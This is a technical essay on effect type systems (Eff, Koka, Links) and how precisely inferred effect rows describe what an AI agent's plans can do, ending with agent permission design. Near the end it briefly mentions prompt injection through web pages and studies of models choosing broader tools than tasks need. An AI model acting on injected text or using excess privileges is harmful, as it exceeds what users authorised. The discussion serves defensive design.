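Eff is an ML-like research language built around handlers. It never has to solve `{exn | e} = {exn}`, because its rules don't require rows to be equal. Pretnar (2013), in *Inferring Algebraic Effects*, collects constraints instead, as Tate and Leijen did before Koka adopted rows. In simplified notation, the result for `catch_errors` is

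```
catch_errors : (() -> {exn | e1} a, exception -> e2 b) -> e3 c
               where e1 ≤ e3, e2 ≤ e3, a ≤ c and b ≤ c
```

`e1` stands for the effects `action` may have apart from throwing, and `e2` for all the effects `on_error` may have, including throwing. With `download`, `e1` is `{fs_read}`, `e2` is `{exn, net}`, and the smallest possible `e3` contains all three labels. The constraints keep the callbacks' effects separate, so `net` isn't added to the type of `load` and `fs_read` isn't added to the type of `download`.

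Eff doesn't show programmers the constraints. It displays `e3` as the union of everything that must fit into it:

`(() -> {exn | e1} a, exception -> e2 a) -> (e1 ∪ e2) a`

Eff uses this union type only for display, unlike the union types that Leijen rejected for Koka, and inference continues with the constraints. The displayed type loses some information by merging `a`, `b` and `c`, but Eff keeps the full type internally.

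Eff can't discard all the constraints. For example, `twice` passes the result of one call to `f` as the argument of the next, so its type is `(a -> b) -> (a -> b)` with the constraint `b ≤ a`. Without the constraint, the type would allow an `f` that can't accept its own results as arguments. Replacing `b` with `a` would exclude some valid uses. Tate and Leijen also had to keep some constraints for `twice`. Pretnar proves that the inferred type and its constraints together describe exactly the types that the rules allow.

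Constraints accumulate quickly because every step of a program adds new variables. Pretnar removes most of these constraints with a technique called garbage collection. For example, while checking `catch_errors`, the algorithm might create a variable `m` for an intermediate result, with `e1 ≤ m` and `m ≤ e3`. It records the consequence, `e1 ≤ e3`, and can then drop both constraints on `m` because `m` doesn't appear in the function's type. In general, the algorithm keeps a constraint between two variables only if the smaller one describes something the function receives and the larger one describes something it produces.

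Without garbage collection, the number of constraints grows exponentially and Pretnar calls the algorithm unusable. With it, the number is roughly quadratic in the size of the type at worst, and usually much lower. Pretnar timed Eff against OCaml, a widely used language without effect types, on four files of nearly identical code. Most of the loading time went into type checking:

| File | Eff | OCaml |
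|---|---|---|
| `garsia_wachs` | 16 ms | 16 ms |
| `list` | 46 ms | 42 ms |
| `map` | 93 ms | 60 ms |
| `set` | 53 ms | 33 ms |

Pretnar's version of Eff also recorded the instance each operation belonged to, such as a particular exception or output channel, so the type of an agent's plan could have a separate entry for each of two mailboxes. This detail was easily lost. If a plan uses a condition to choose between the mailboxes and then handles mail to the chosen one, the checker can't determine which was chosen, so both entries stay in the type.

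Karachalias, Pretnar and colleagues (2020) report in *Explicit Effect Subtyping* that an earlier optimizing compiler for Eff was fast but very fragile. Its internal language had no written types, so a faulty optimization could break a program's typing without anyone noticing. They blame the fragility on this lack of types combined with subtyping, and say that garbage collection of constraints made it worse. Their new internal language, which no longer has instances, marks every use of subeffecting with an explicit cast, so a faulty optimization now tends to produce a type error. They prove that the casts and effect labels can be erased without changing how programs run.

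Karachalias and colleagues rejected rows because of what they call the poisoning problem. If one branch of a conditional reads a file and the other only returns a fixed text, unification gives both branches the label `fs_read`. The compiler must then treat the harmless branch as effectful too, which makes it slower. Constraints avoid this, but even small functions get long types. In the new Eff, the Koka type of `start`, `(() -> e a) -> e a`, becomes

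```
start : (() -> e1 a) -> e2 b
        where a ≤ b and e1 ≤ e2
```

The inference algorithm still finds principal types if the constraints count as part of the type. The rules would also accept `finish`, the harmless plan that Koka rejects because it calls a pure callback after asking for approval. Eff can cast the callback's empty row to `{approve}` at the call, whether or not the callback is a parameter.

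Hillerström and Lindley describe the trade-off in similar terms. Rows can replace subeffecting as long as functions stay polymorphic in their effects, but subeffecting also applies inside the types of callbacks. With subeffecting, a tool that accepts callbacks with `fs_read` can replace one that accepts only pure callbacks. Links requires an explicit cast for this, which in their experience programmers rarely need.

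### Any callback except one that sends mail

Suppose that the office agent has a tool `quietly(f)`, which simply calls `f` but should refuse any callback that sends mail. In Links, a flag expresses this:

`quietly : (() -> {mail- | e} a) -> {mail- | e} a`

A callback that reads a file has the row `{fs_read | e1}`. Unification adds `mail-` to that row and `fs_read` to `e`, and the call type-checks. A callback that calls `send_mail` has `mail` present in its row, which clashes with `mail-`, so Links rejects the call.

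The flag has a side effect on the rest of the plan. In Links, as in Koka, consecutive lines must have the same row. A plan that calls `quietly` on one line and `send_mail` on the next would need `mail` to be both absent and present, so the type above bans mail from the surrounding code as well. The programmer can avoid this with a callback that is itself polymorphic:

`quietly : (forall p. () -> {mail{p} | e} a) -> {mail{q} | e} a`

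The callback must now type-check for every `p`, including absent, so it still can't send mail. `q` is separate and describes the surrounding plan, which may send mail. Hillerström and Lindley recommend using polymorphic arguments like this in place of many casts. The programmer has to write the type, though, because ordinary Hindley–Milner inference doesn't infer polymorphic parameter types.

Koka has no flag for absence. The only way to exclude `mail` is a closed row that lists everything else:

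```
quietly : (() -> <fs_read, fs_write, net, approve> a)
          -> <fs_read, fs_write, net, approve> a
```

This rejects `send_mail`, but the row of every call now has all four labels, even if the callback only reads a file. Someone also has to update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool. Leijen calls this less modular than flags, though it had not caused problems in practice. A Koka programmer could instead have `quietly` handle `mail` by refusing each message. Its type would be `(() -> <mail | e> a) -> e a`, which keeps `e` open, but `quietly` would then accept callbacks that try to send mail and block the messages only at run time.

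Pretnar's version of Eff can't express the restriction. Pretnar distinguishes descriptive effect systems, which describe what a program may do, from prescriptive ones, which limit it, and designed Eff's to be descriptive. Effects therefore never cause a type error. Pretnar mentions upper bounds on effects as a possible extension, which would let a type bound the `mail` entry by the empty set and leave all other effects open, much like `mail-` in Links. The language of Karachalias and colleagues has upper bounds, but only on whole collections of effects, so excluding `mail` again means listing every other effect.

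The difference shows when the agent gets a sixth tool, `post_chat`, with the new label `chat`:

| Callback passed to `quietly` | Koka, closed row | Links, `mail-` | Eff (Pretnar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads a file | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| sends mail | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| posts to a chat | rejected | accepted | accepted |

Whether `quietly` should accept a callback that uses `post_chat` depends on why the restriction exists. If the plan sends its own summary by mail and a second message would confuse people, accepting the callback, as Links does, is correct. If the restriction is meant to keep confidential files inside the office, a chat message can leak them as easily as mail, and the flag still allows it. Koka's list excludes the new tool until someone decides to add it.

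## Where an inferred row says more than the plan can do

A sound effect row lists everything a plan can do, but it may also list things the plan can't do. If the office agent's user forbids `mail`, a plan that can't send mail is still refused when its row includes that label. Some extra labels come from how the plan is written and others from the type system, so the remedy depends on the cause.

### False labels and idle labels

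Precision compares three sets of labels. For a plan *p* and one of its runs *r*:

- `R(p)` contains the labels in the inferred row of *p*.
- `C(p)` contains every label that at least one run of *p* can perform, given any inputs and any answers from tools and people.
- `D(r)` contains the labels of the actions that happen during *r*.

By definition, `D(r) ⊆ C(p)`, and by soundness, `C(p) ⊆ R(p)`. A false label is in `R(p)` but not in `C(p)`, so no run can perform it. An idle label is in `C(p)` but not in `D(r)`, so some run can perform it but this one doesn't. An inferred row is precise if it has no false labels, that is, if `R(p) = C(p)`. The sets ignore repeated labels and any action that a handler inside the plan intercepts. The same definitions apply to calls of a function inside a plan.

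The plan `send_report` has the row `<fs_read, approve, mail>`, which is precise. If the person answers no, `mail` is idle in that run.

Only false labels are errors of inference. The checker must choose one row before the plan runs, and that row has to be right for every run. Leaving out a false label could never make the row wrong, but if the checker left out `mail` because most people answer no, the row would be wrong as soon as somebody answered yes.

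Watching a program run can't distinguish a false label from an idle one. Gedell, Gustavsson and Svenningsson met this problem in *Polymorphism, Subtyping, Whole Program Analysis and Accurate Data Types in Usage Analysis*, where the analysis predicts whether a Haskell program will use a computed value more than once. They scored its predictions against the best ones consistent with an actual run, and note that even a perfect analysis may score below 100% because it has to allow for other inputs. Agent logs have the same limit. If a plan has run a thousand times without sending mail, its `mail` label may be false or idle.

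Combining the effects of two callbacks does not by itself create false labels. The row of `get_page`, `<fs_read, net>`, is precise because some runs try the saved page and then fetch the page from the web. The extra `net` in the row of its file-reading callback is harmless because `fallback` returns a string and the callback doesn't outlive the call.

### Callbacks that share a row variable

The extra label does matter if the higher-order tool returns one of its callbacks. For example, `probe` tries out two callbacks and returns the first for later use:

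```
fun probe(f, g)
  f()
  g()
  f

fun get_reader(path, address)
  probe(fn() read_file(path), fn() send_mail(address, "Test"))
```

The function that `get_reader` returns can only read a file. Koka infers its type as follows:

1. The calls in `probe` give `f : () -> e1 a` and `g : () -> e2 b`.
2. Consecutive lines must have the same row, so `e1` and `e2` become one variable, `e`.
3. The last line returns `f`, so the result has the type of `f`: `probe : (() -> e a, () -> e b) -> e (() -> e a)`
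4. In `get_reader`, the callbacks have the rows `<fs_read | e1>` and `<mail | e2>`, with fresh variables. Unification turns both into `<fs_read, mail | e3>`.

The result is

```
get_reader : (string, string)
             -> <fs_read, mail | e3> (() -> <fs_read, mail | e3> string)
```

The `mail` on the outer arrow is correct because `get_reader` sends a test message, but the `mail` on the inner arrow is false. If a later plan passes the returned function to a tool that refuses callbacks with `mail`, Koka rejects the call. The variable `e3` also links the two arrows, so the returned function picks up further labels from the plan that calls `get_reader`.

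With subtype constraints, the callbacks keep separate variables. In simplified notation, the type of `probe` is

```
probe : (() -> e1 a, () -> e2 b) -> e3 (() -> e1 a)
        where e1 ≤ e3 and e2 ≤ e3
```

In `get_reader`, the smallest solution is `e1 = {fs_read}`, `e2 = {mail}` and `e3 = {fs_read, mail}`. The returned function has the row `e1`, so its type is `() -> {fs_read} string`, without a false label. *Deciding not to Decide* uses types that store the constraints alongside the variables and require each use of the function to satisfy them.

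An annotation helps only partly. In a language that allows polymorphic parameters, the programmer could declare `f` as `forall e. () -> <fs_read | e> a`. The checker can then choose a different `e` for the call to `f` and for the returned function, which keeps `mail` out of the returned function's row. But `probe` now accepts a first callback only if it has no effects other than reading files. Koka has no annotation that works for arbitrary callbacks, because the row of `probe` would need two variables. Renaming `f`, which made Koka accept `finish`, doesn't help in `probe` either, because the row of `f` was closed in `finish` but is now a variable that the caller will fill in.

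The programmer can often avoid the problem by naming the tool before passing it on:

```
fun reader() read_file(path)
probe(reader, fn() send_mail(address, "Test"))
reader()
```

Each use of `reader` has its own row variable, so the use inside `probe` gains `mail`, but the last line has only `fs_read`. This works if the plan can ignore the function that `probe` returns. It fails if the higher-order tool chooses between its callbacks or wraps one in new code, because the plan then needs the returned function.

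### Poisoning

This loss is an example of the poisoning problem, which is why Karachalias and colleagues rejected rows. The name comes from program analysis. In *Once Upon a Polymorphic Type*, Wansbrough and Peyton Jones (1998) describe the problem for usage analysis, the kind of analysis that Gedell and colleagues later measured. Suppose `f` adds one to its argument, and a program calls it on `a` and on `b`. The program uses `a` again elsewhere, so the type of `a` must allow repeated use. Without subtyping, the parameter of `f` must have the same type as `a`, and so must `b`, although the program uses `b` only once. Wansbrough and Peyton Jones write that "one call to f 'poisons' all the others".

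They considered two solutions. With polymorphism, each call to `f` gets its own copy of `f`'s type. With subtyping, `f` has one type but accepts any argument that allows at least as much use as `f` needs. They chose subtyping because they feared that polymorphism's extra variables would slow the compiler down, since even a modest function might need dozens.

*An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (Bauer and Pretnar, 2013) applies the second cure to effects. In its example, a conditional chooses between `ignore`, which discards its message, and a function that prints it. With subtyping, `ignore` gets the printing label only inside the conditional and keeps its empty row elsewhere.

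Koka gets the same result through polymorphism, because `ignore` is a named function. This doesn't work for parameters such as the `f` of `probe`.

Gedell and colleagues measured both cures in a full-scale usage analysis for Haskell. They switched polymorphism and subtyping off in turn and ran each version on programs of 74 to 2,391 lines. The scores compare each version's annotations with the best possible ones:

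| Version | Unoptimized code | Optimized code |
|---|---|---|
| Polymorphism and subtyping | 49.86% | 11.45% |
| Polymorphism only | 43.56% | 8.9% |
| Subtyping only | 18.05% | 6.57% |
| Neither | 3.56% | 0.92% |

Polymorphism and subtyping each help a great deal, but adding the second helps less because their benefits overlap. Polymorphism helped more than subtyping, contrary to what Wansbrough and Peyton Jones had expected. According to Gedell and colleagues, the pair later found their own version without polymorphism almost useless in practice.

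The ranking supports Koka's choice of polymorphism, but the percentages don't apply to effects. Usage analysis has only two annotations, "at most once" and "possibly more often", whereas an agent may have dozens of labels. The polymorphism-only version also kept constraints between its variables, and Koka's types have no such constraints. When Gedell and colleagues banned constraints on polymorphic variables but kept subtyping, the score on unoptimized code fell from 49.86% to 38.75%.

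### Tools in a list

All elements of a list must have the same type. If they are functions, they must also have the same row:

```
val sources = [read_file, web_get]
val local = first(sources)
```

Koka infers

```
sources : list<string -> <fs_read, net> string>
local   : string -> <fs_read, net> string
```

Here `first` returns the first element of a list. That element is always `read_file`, so `net` is a false label on `local`. If the plan instead let the user choose which element to take, `net` would be correct, because the plan might get `web_get`.

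Constraints keep `read_file` free of `net` elsewhere in the plan, but they don't help here because the list has a single element type, whose row must include both `fs_read` and `net`. Annotating `local` with `<fs_read>` doesn't help either, because the checker can't verify the annotation and so rejects the plan.

A pair works better, because each component has its own type:

`(read_file, web_get) : (string -> <fs_read> string, string -> <net> string)`

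A record with named fields does the same. The drawback is that the program fixes the number of components in advance, so `for_each` can't go through them and an agent can't add a tool while running. A data type with several cases avoids this:

```
type source
  Local(read : string -> <fs_read> string)
  Remote(get : string -> <net> string)
```

A `list<source>` can have any length. When the plan takes out an element, it checks which case the element is, and a function from a `Local` element has only the `fs_read` label. Someone has to define a case for each combination of labels that the plan should distinguish. Some research languages also have lists whose type records each element's type, but the checker must then work out which element the plan takes.

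The same loss affects plans that store unfinished work. *Modal Effect Types* (Tang, White and colleagues, 2025) discusses a scheduler that keeps suspended processes in a queue and resumes them in turn. In a row-based language, the type of a process needs an effect parameter, `proc<e>`, and the queue has type `list<proc<e>>`. If one process reads files and another sends mail, the type of each includes both labels. The paper's proposed type system needs no effect parameter here, but the functions in a list still share one set of permitted effects.

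More detailed types for data can also become very large. Gedell and colleagues gave each part of a data type its own annotation variable where possible. The number of variables can grow exponentially as data types refer to one another, and one type in the Haskell compiler GHC needed more than two million. Limiting each type to 100 variables lowered the score on unoptimized code only slightly, from 49.86% to 48.31%, but a limit of ten lowered it to 33.11%.

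### Parameters used at two types

Even a pair gets false labels if both of its components come from the same parameter. In the following program, `retrying` turns a tool into one that tries again after a failure, and `make_both` applies some such wrapper to two tools:

```
fun retrying(f)
  fn(x) retry(fn() f(x))

fun make_both(wrap)
  (wrap(read_file), wrap(web_get))
```

The type of `retrying` is `(a -> e b) -> <> (a -> e b)`, so it returns a function with the same effects as its argument. But within `make_both`, `wrap` is a parameter, and Hindley–Milner inference gives a parameter only one type. The argument of `wrap` must therefore have a row that fits both tools:

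```
make_both : ((string -> <fs_read, net | e> string) -> e1 b) -> e1 (b, b)
```

In `make_both(retrying)`, both components get the type `string -> <fs_read, net | e> string`. The `net` label is wrong for the first component, and the `fs_read` label is wrong for the second. Using constraints alone gives the same result, because `wrap` would still have one argument type with one row.

An annotation removes the false labels here. The programmer declares

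`wrap : forall e. (string -> e string) -> <> (string -> e string)`

and the checker can set `e` to `<fs_read>` in one call and `<net>` in the other. The components then have the types `string -> <fs_read> string` and `string -> <net> string`. However, this `make_both` rejects a wrapper that writes each call to a log file, because the function it returns has an effect that its argument may lack.

*Higher ranked Exception Types* presents a type system for exceptions that can avoid this restriction, along with an inference algorithm. Its effects form a small language with sets and functions. In this style, `wrap` could be typed as turning a tool with effect `e` into one with effect `F(e)`, where `F` depends on the wrapper. The components would have the effects `F({fs_read})` and `F({net})`. For `retrying`, `F` leaves the set unchanged, and for the logging wrapper it adds `fs_write`.

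*Deciding not to Decide* reduces the annotation to the quantifier, `forall e`, and lets the checker work out where `e` belongs. Its central difficulty is that some functions then have no principal type. An example in the office agent's terms is

```
audit : (string -> <fs_read> string) -> <mail> string

fun check(h : forall e. string -> string)
  h(audit(h))
```

There are two ways to complete the type of `h`:

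| Type of `h` | Row of `check` | Callbacks that `check` accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `forall e. string -> e string` | `<mail>` | pure functions |
| `forall e. string -> <fs_read> string` | `<fs_read, mail>` | pure functions and those that read files |

Neither type is an instance of the other. If every caller passes a pure function, the second type's `fs_read` label is false, but if any caller passes a function that reads files, the first type is too strict. The algorithm therefore chooses between them only after analyzing how the rest of the program uses `check`.

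Recursive functions have a similar restriction, because ordinary Hindley–Milner inference also gives a function's name only one type inside its own body. The restriction seems to matter little in practice. When Gedell and colleagues lifted it, their score on unoptimized code rose only from 49.14% to 49.86%.

### Branches that cannot run

A row depends on the types of a function's arguments but not on their values. For example, this tool saves a text and can also mail it to the records office:

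```
fun archive(path, text, notify)
  write_file(path, text)
  if notify then send_mail("records", text)

fun save_draft(path, text)
  archive(path, text, False)
```

Both functions have the row `<fs_write, mail>`. This is precise for `archive`, even though it doesn't use `mail` when `notify` is `False`. But the `mail` label is false for `save_draft`, which always passes `False` and so never uses `mail`.

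If the programmer annotates `save_draft` with `<fs_write>`, the checker rejects it. The programmer can instead remove the `mail` label with a handler that refuses every message, as with `quietly`. If the programmer is right about the branch, the handler has nothing to do; otherwise it blocks the message.

A cleaner solution is to replace the Boolean value with a callback:

```
fun archive(path, text, notify)
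  write_file(path, text)
  notify(text)

fun save_draft(path, text)
  archive(path, text, fn(t) ())
```

The type of `archive` is now

`(string, string, string -> <fs_write | e> ()) -> <fs_write | e> ()`

The callback in `save_draft` does nothing, so `save_draft` has the row `<fs_write>`. A plan that needs to notify the records office passes a callback that calls `send_mail`, and only that plan has `mail` in its row.

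Another option is to track values as well as effects, which researchers have mostly studied for exceptions. Leroy and Pessaux (2000), in *Type-based analysis of uncaught exceptions*, use rows to approximate both the exceptions that escape from a program and the values it returns. *Type based exception analysis* looks at functional programs whose case distinctions don't cover every possible form of the data. These programs fail if they meet a missing case, but many never do because they maintain rules about their data that the types don't express. An analysis that ignores these rules overwhelms programmers with false warnings, so the proposed type system tracks exceptions, data and the dependencies between them.

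*Detection of Uncaught Exceptions in Functional Programs by Abstract Interpretation* (Lermusiaux and Montagu, 2024) goes further and replaces effect types with a separate analysis that describes the values and exceptions that may occur at each point in an OCaml program. These descriptions can express, for example, that a red node in a red-black tree never has a red child. In a program that only calls `archive` through `save_draft`, such an analysis could find that `notify` is always `False` and disregard the call to `send_mail`. The tool, tested on 290 programs, doesn't yet support programs that make system calls, so it would need descriptions of what an agent's tools return.

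No method can find every branch that never runs. If a plan runs an arbitrary computation and then calls `send_mail`, the label `mail` is false exactly when the computation never finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. A sound checker that gives every plan a row must therefore include false labels in some rows.

Koka's `div` label has the same problem. A function that counts down from an integer to zero gets `div` although it always finishes, because the termination check looks only for shrinking data structures. Leijen describes the check as quite limited but prefers a predictable analysis with clear rules.

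### Labels that cover too much

Koka gives its `print` function the effect `io`, short for a row that covers reading and writing global memory, exceptions, non-termination (`div`) and non-deterministic results. A function that only prints "hello" therefore has `div` in its row, even though it can't run forever.

A single broad label, like `wild` in Links, can be true but uninformative. If all five of the office agent's tools had one label, `office`, that label would be correct on a plan that only reads a folder, because the plan does use an office tool. The lost detail becomes visible only when `office` is expanded into the actions it covers, most of which the plan can't perform.

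The tools' types already lack the necessary information, so neither better inference nor an annotation on the plan can fix this. Someone has to give the tools narrower labels. How narrow depends on what the labels are for. Leijen describes a function that splits a web program into a server part, with the effect `io`, and a browser part, with `dom` and `div`. These broad effects are enough to stop browser code from calling functions that only work on the server. Even `mail` would be too broad for a user who wants to allow mail to colleagues but not to strangers.

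Narrower labels also create more opportunities for poisoning. Bauer and Pretnar's system can have a separate label for each instance of an effect, such as one for each of two mailboxes, `work` and `home`. If a plan uses a condition to choose between them, then without subtyping, `work` itself gets the type "`work` or `home`". A handler for mail from `work` then can't remove either label, because the handler's type no longer shows which mailbox it handles. Subtyping lets `work` keep its exact type.

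The broadest row allows everything. *Backwards-Compatible Row-Based Exceptions in ML* (van Collem, de Vilhena and Krebbers, 2026) uses such a row, written ⊤, to add exception tracking to languages with large amounts of existing code. A function without exception information gets ⊤, which means it may raise any exception. Programmers can then give functions more precise types one at a time, and code that relies on the old types still type-checks. An agent could treat tools from unfamiliar servers the same way. A plan that calls one of them would have the row ⊤ until someone found out what the tool does and gave it proper labels.

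## How precision changes as a plan grows

The plans so far have been a few lines long. Each additional step can add labels to a plan's row, but a single run takes only one path through the plan. A run of a longer plan therefore tends to leave more of the row's labels unused, at least until the row contains every possible label.

### What adds labels and what removes them

If one step has the row ε₁ and the next has ε₂, the two together have ε₁ ∪ ε₂. A conditional takes the union of its test and its branches. Delegation, in which a plan calls another plan or an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, adds the whole row on the callee's arrow. None of these rules removes a label. Koka gets the same result by making all the parts share one row that contains every part's labels.

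In Leijen's core rules for Koka, only catching an exception and enclosing local state remove a label. In ETAS, the agent language of Tan and colleagues, rows also join by union, and handlers remove labels.

Suppose a plan collects lines of text in a local mutable list, joins them and returns the result. Changing the list has the effect `st<h>`, where `h` stands for the memory region that holds the list. If `h` appears nowhere else in the types of the function's arguments, result, other effects or surrounding variables, no code outside the function can observe the changes, and Koka removes `st<h>` automatically. Leijen reports that almost all functions in a Markdown processor written in Koka have empty rows, although many use local state for speed. The exceptions are a handful of functions at the top, such as those that read the input files.

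A plan can't enclose `send_mail` in this way, because the message reaches somebody outside the plan. A handler can remove the `mail` label only by changing what the plan does, as the earlier test handler did by saving messages to a file. If a handler passes the message to the real `send_mail`, the handler's own code has the `mail` label, so the label returns to the row.

### Three tools at every stage

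Suppose that the office agent now has ten tools, each with its own label, and that a plan chooses one of three tools at each stage:

| Stage | Tools | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a text | `read_file`, `web_get`, `query_db` | `fs_read`, `net`, `db_read` |
| 2. Record it | `write_file`, `add_event`, `print_page` | `fs_write`, `calendar`, `print` |
| 3. Tell somebody | `send_mail`, `post_chat`, `send_text` | `mail`, `chat`, `sms` |
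| 4. Get confirmation | `ask_person`, `send_mail`, `post_chat` | `approve`, `mail`, `chat` |

The function for the first stage might look like this:

```
fun find(source)
  match source
    Saved(path)  -> read_file(path)
    Web(address) -> web_get(address)
    Table(query) -> query_db(query)
```

A plan with only the first stage has three labels in its row, one from each branch. Adding the second stage brings the total to six, and adding the third brings it to nine. The fourth stage adds only `approve`, for a maximum of ten. A run performs one action per stage, so after three stages it has used only three of the nine labels. All nine are still accurate if the caller can choose freely at each stage.

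In general, with *n* labels, *b* tools per stage and no overlap between stages, the row after *k* stages has min(*n*, *bk*) labels, and a run performs at most min(*n*, *k*) of them. With three tools per stage, a run leaves two thirds of the row's labels unused until the row contains all *n*. After that the gap narrows, because the row can't grow but the run can still perform new labels. If the stages offer the ten labels in rotation and each run picks one of the three tools at random at each stage, an average run performs about seven different labels in ten stages and about nine in twenty.

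The row stays precise as the plan grows, but it becomes less useful. Once it contains all ten labels, it excludes no effects, and every longer plan of this kind has the same row.

The row grows more slowly if neighbouring stages share tools. If each stage shares *s* labels with the one before and otherwise introduces new ones, the row has min(10, 3 + (*k* − 1)(3 − *s*)) labels:

| Stages | None shared | One shared | Two shared | Same three every time |
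|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

A three-stage run can perform three different labels in every column. At least six labels go unused if the stages share no tools, four if they share one, two if they share two, and possibly none if they all offer the same three. A long plan can therefore have a short row if its stages reuse the same few tools.

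### When idle labels become false

All the surplus labels so far are idle, because the caller chooses the tools. They become false when another function fixes the choices:

```
fun report(source, place, channel)
  val text = find(source)
  record(place, text)
  tell(channel, text)

fun daily_report()
  report(Saved("sales.txt"), Paper, Mail("director"))
```

`daily_report` always reads a file, prints it and mails it, but its row has the same nine labels as the row of `report`, and six of them are false. If `daily_report` let its caller choose the source and fixed only the other two choices, four labels would be false and two would be idle. Each choice that a function fixes turns two idle labels into false ones.

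This count assumes that the stages share no tools. If a plan with all four stages fixes only its last choice, always calling `ask_person`, the labels `mail` and `chat` are still accurate because the third stage can perform those effects.

As with `archive`, callbacks avoid the false labels:

```
fun report(find, record, tell)
  val text = find()
  record(text)
  tell(text)

fun daily_report()
  report(fn() read_file("sales.txt"),
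         print_page,
         fn(text) send_mail("director", text))
```

The row of `report` is now a variable, and Koka infers `<fs_read, print, mail>` for `daily_report`. Each stage adds one label instead of three, so a plan needs ten stages with different tools to reach the ceiling.

### When a model picks the tool

Callbacks help only if the program determines which tool to pass. In the usual agent loop, the model decides that while the program runs:

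```
fun agent(context, tools)
  match ask_model(context, tools)
    Finish(answer)    -> answer
    Call(name, input) ->
      val use = lookup(tools, name)
      agent(context + use(input), tools)
```

The tools are in a list, so they share a row. Leaving aside `div` and any label for the call to the model, the type is

`agent : (string, list<tool<e>>) -> e string`

where `tool<e>` is a name together with a function whose row is `e`. If the list contains all ten tools, `e` has all ten labels. The row is the same whether the task is to organize a conference or to look up a phone number, and even a run that finishes without calling any tool has it.

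These labels are idle but not false, because the checker has to allow for any answer from the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the sequence of tool calls depends on a context that includes untrusted data, such as retrieved documents and messages from sub-agents. A sentence in a web page could lead the model to call a tool that the task never required.

Models also call unnecessary tools when no one is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models tasks that less powerful tools could complete. Six of the models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The rates rose after tool calls failed, because many agents quickly switched to broader tools. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools an agent calls with the fewest that the request requires, for example when a user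 only asks a banking agent to check a balance. Both papers measure models' choices rather than the precision of types, but they show why an idle label in a loop's row deserves attention.

The simplest way to shorten an agent's row is to permit it fewer tools. ETAS requires each agent to declare its permitted tools and checks every call the model proposes against that list. An agent with only one reading tool can then have a row with one label. In practice, the lists are often long. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers are tempted to give an agent a broad set of tools at the start, because its usefulness depends on flexibility. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counted 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, or about nine per server. At that average, an agent connected to three servers has about 27 tools.

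Broader labels would shorten the row without making it more informative. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) groups the resources that MCP servers use into files, memory, network and system. With only these labels, two stages of a plan could be enough to put all four in the row, and the file label would cover both reading and deleting.

### Sub-agents

An agent that can delegate has the labels of its own tools and those of every sub-agent it may call. Suppose each agent has three tools, each agent above the lowest level has two sub-agents, and no two agents share a tool. An agent at the lowest level has three labels, and an agent one level up has 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. An agent at the next level would have 3 + 2 × 9 = 21, but there are only ten labels, so its row contains all of them. In a chain where each agent has only one sub-agent, the row grows from three labels to six, nine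 and then ten, as in the stages above.

Recursion does not reduce precision in this way. If an agent can start copies of itself with the same tools, its row must satisfy `ε = own ∪ ε`, where `own` contains the labels of its tools. The smallest solution is `ε = own`, so the copies add no tool labels however deeply they are nested.

Inference expands the parent's row to include the child's labels. A permission system can work in the opposite direction, as in *DelegateGuard* (2026), where the user's authorization sets the outer limit and each delegation can only narrow it. In both cases the child's labels are a subset of the parent's. But if a sub-agent needs `mail` and its parent lacks it, inference adds `mail` to the parent's row, whereas DelegateGuard does not let the sub-agent send mail. A long inferred row at the top of a hierarchy may therefore come entirely from one sub-agent at the bottom.

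### What splitting a plan recovers

The checker can keep a row for each stage as well as one for the whole plan. In the three-stage version of `report` that chooses its own tools, `find`, `record` and `tell` have three labels each, and the plan's row has nine. If the plan's row were the only limit, each stage could perform any of the nine actions, giving 27 combinations of stage and label. Separate rows allow only nine combinations. For example, they rule out a version of `find` that sends mail, even though the plan as a whole may send it.

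Splitting the plan shows where each effect can happen. It doesn't shorten the row of the whole plan or remove the idle labels within a stage, since `find` still has three labels and performs one. The same method works for a model-driven loop. A program can run one agent with only the three tools for finding a text, take its answer as plain text, and pass that to a second agent with only the tools for recording it. This is less flexible, because the second agent can't look anything up unless the program provides for that.

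Some systems narrow permissions within a program or a run. The programming interface in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has a `requestNetwork` function that takes a set of host names and a block of code and gives that block network access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes AgenTRIM, which filters an agent's tools at each step.

In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) measured how much separate limits help in ordinary software. They took five large programs written in Go, including Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and recorded which of 17 kinds of privileged operation each package used under a normal workload. In Kubernetes, the median package used three. They then created 3,265 altered programs by inserting malicious code into one package at a time. Limits for each package caught 98% of them, while a single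 limit for the whole program caught 32%. In Kubernetes, the single limit missed every case of code that stole configuration data, because the rest of the program already used all the operations the malicious code needed.

These limits came from watching programs run, so they have no false labels. Unlike a sound effect row, they may omit labels that a different workload would need.

### Measurements on ordinary software

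No published study appears to have measured how many labels in the inferred rows of agent plans are false or idle. Tan and colleagues test whether the ETAS compiler accepts and rejects the right programs, which doesn't measure this. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several other static analyses of agents, which examine such things as workflow structure, tool effects and privacy leaks. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes how to compute an upper bound on the effects of an agent's scripts, with a "top" element, much like the row ⊤, for code that the analysis can't follow.

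The nearest large-scale evidence comes from tools that search software packages for privileged operations. One of them, Capslock, which Google announced in 2023, follows calls from a Go package through all its dependencies to standard library functions that open files, use the network or start other programs. It reports these abilities as capabilities, a looser use of the word than the one in which a capability is a value that a program must hold to perform an effect.

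Capslock's lists resemble effect rows but have no row variables to stand for a callback's effects, so Capslock has to work out from the whole program which functions a call might reach. The lists are also not a sound upper bound, because Capslock doesn't report certain concurrency errors that can make a program call any function.

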